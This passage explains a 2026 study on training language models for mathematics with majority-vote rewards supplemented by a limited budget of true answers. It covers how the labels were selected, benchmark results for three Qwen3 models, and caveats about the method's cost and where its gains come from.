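The Lean trial needed no human answers, but its method works only for mathematics that software can formalize. A more general approach is to use votes for most problems and pay people to answer the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* with a budget of true answers for 20% of the problems in each training step.

A label is most valuable where it changes the update most. Suppose that six of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other two are correct. Rewarding the majority answer gives each of the six an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two −1.73. Rewarding the true answer instead reverses all eight signs. If the other two rollouts are also wrong, all eight fail against the true answer, so the label only cancels a bad update. The team measures the change as the distance between the two sets of advantages,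 which is 5.66 in the first case and 2.83 in the second.

Nobody can calculate this distance before buying the label, so two small classifiers estimate it from information such as how the answers are distributed and how long the responses are. The first predicts whether the vote is right, and training uses the vote if it probably is. The second predicts which of the remaining labels would change the update most. The team buys those labels, and training skips the other problems.

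The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

| Source of the answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, with true answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Selected votes, with true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

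Choosing which labels to add to the votes closed 88% of the gap between votes and full answer keys for the largest model, 71% for the smallest and 55% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding randomly chosen labels made almost no difference.

However, models trained on the random labels without any votes did better than models trained on the mixture. The wrong votes on the other 80% of problems were cancelling the benefit of the true answers. Much of the full method's improvement may therefore come from leaving out bad votes, which costs nothing, and less from choosing which labels to buy. The selected votes also helped, since removing them lowered the scores of all three models.

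The budget is also less strict than it sounds. Training went through the problems twice, so labeling 20% of the problems in each step could cover up to 40% of the set if the second pass labeled different ones. When Wang, Lu and colleagues raised the budget to 40% per step, the smallest model did as well as it did when trained with every answer.

These answers came from the existing *DAPO* answer key, so the team didn't have to pay for labels. For new problems, the cost would depend on which ones the method selects for labelling. It tends to select problems that the policy sometimes solves but usually gets wrong, and for a strong model those are likely to be hard for people too. Labelling a fifth of the problems could therefore cost well over a fifth of what it would cost to label them all.
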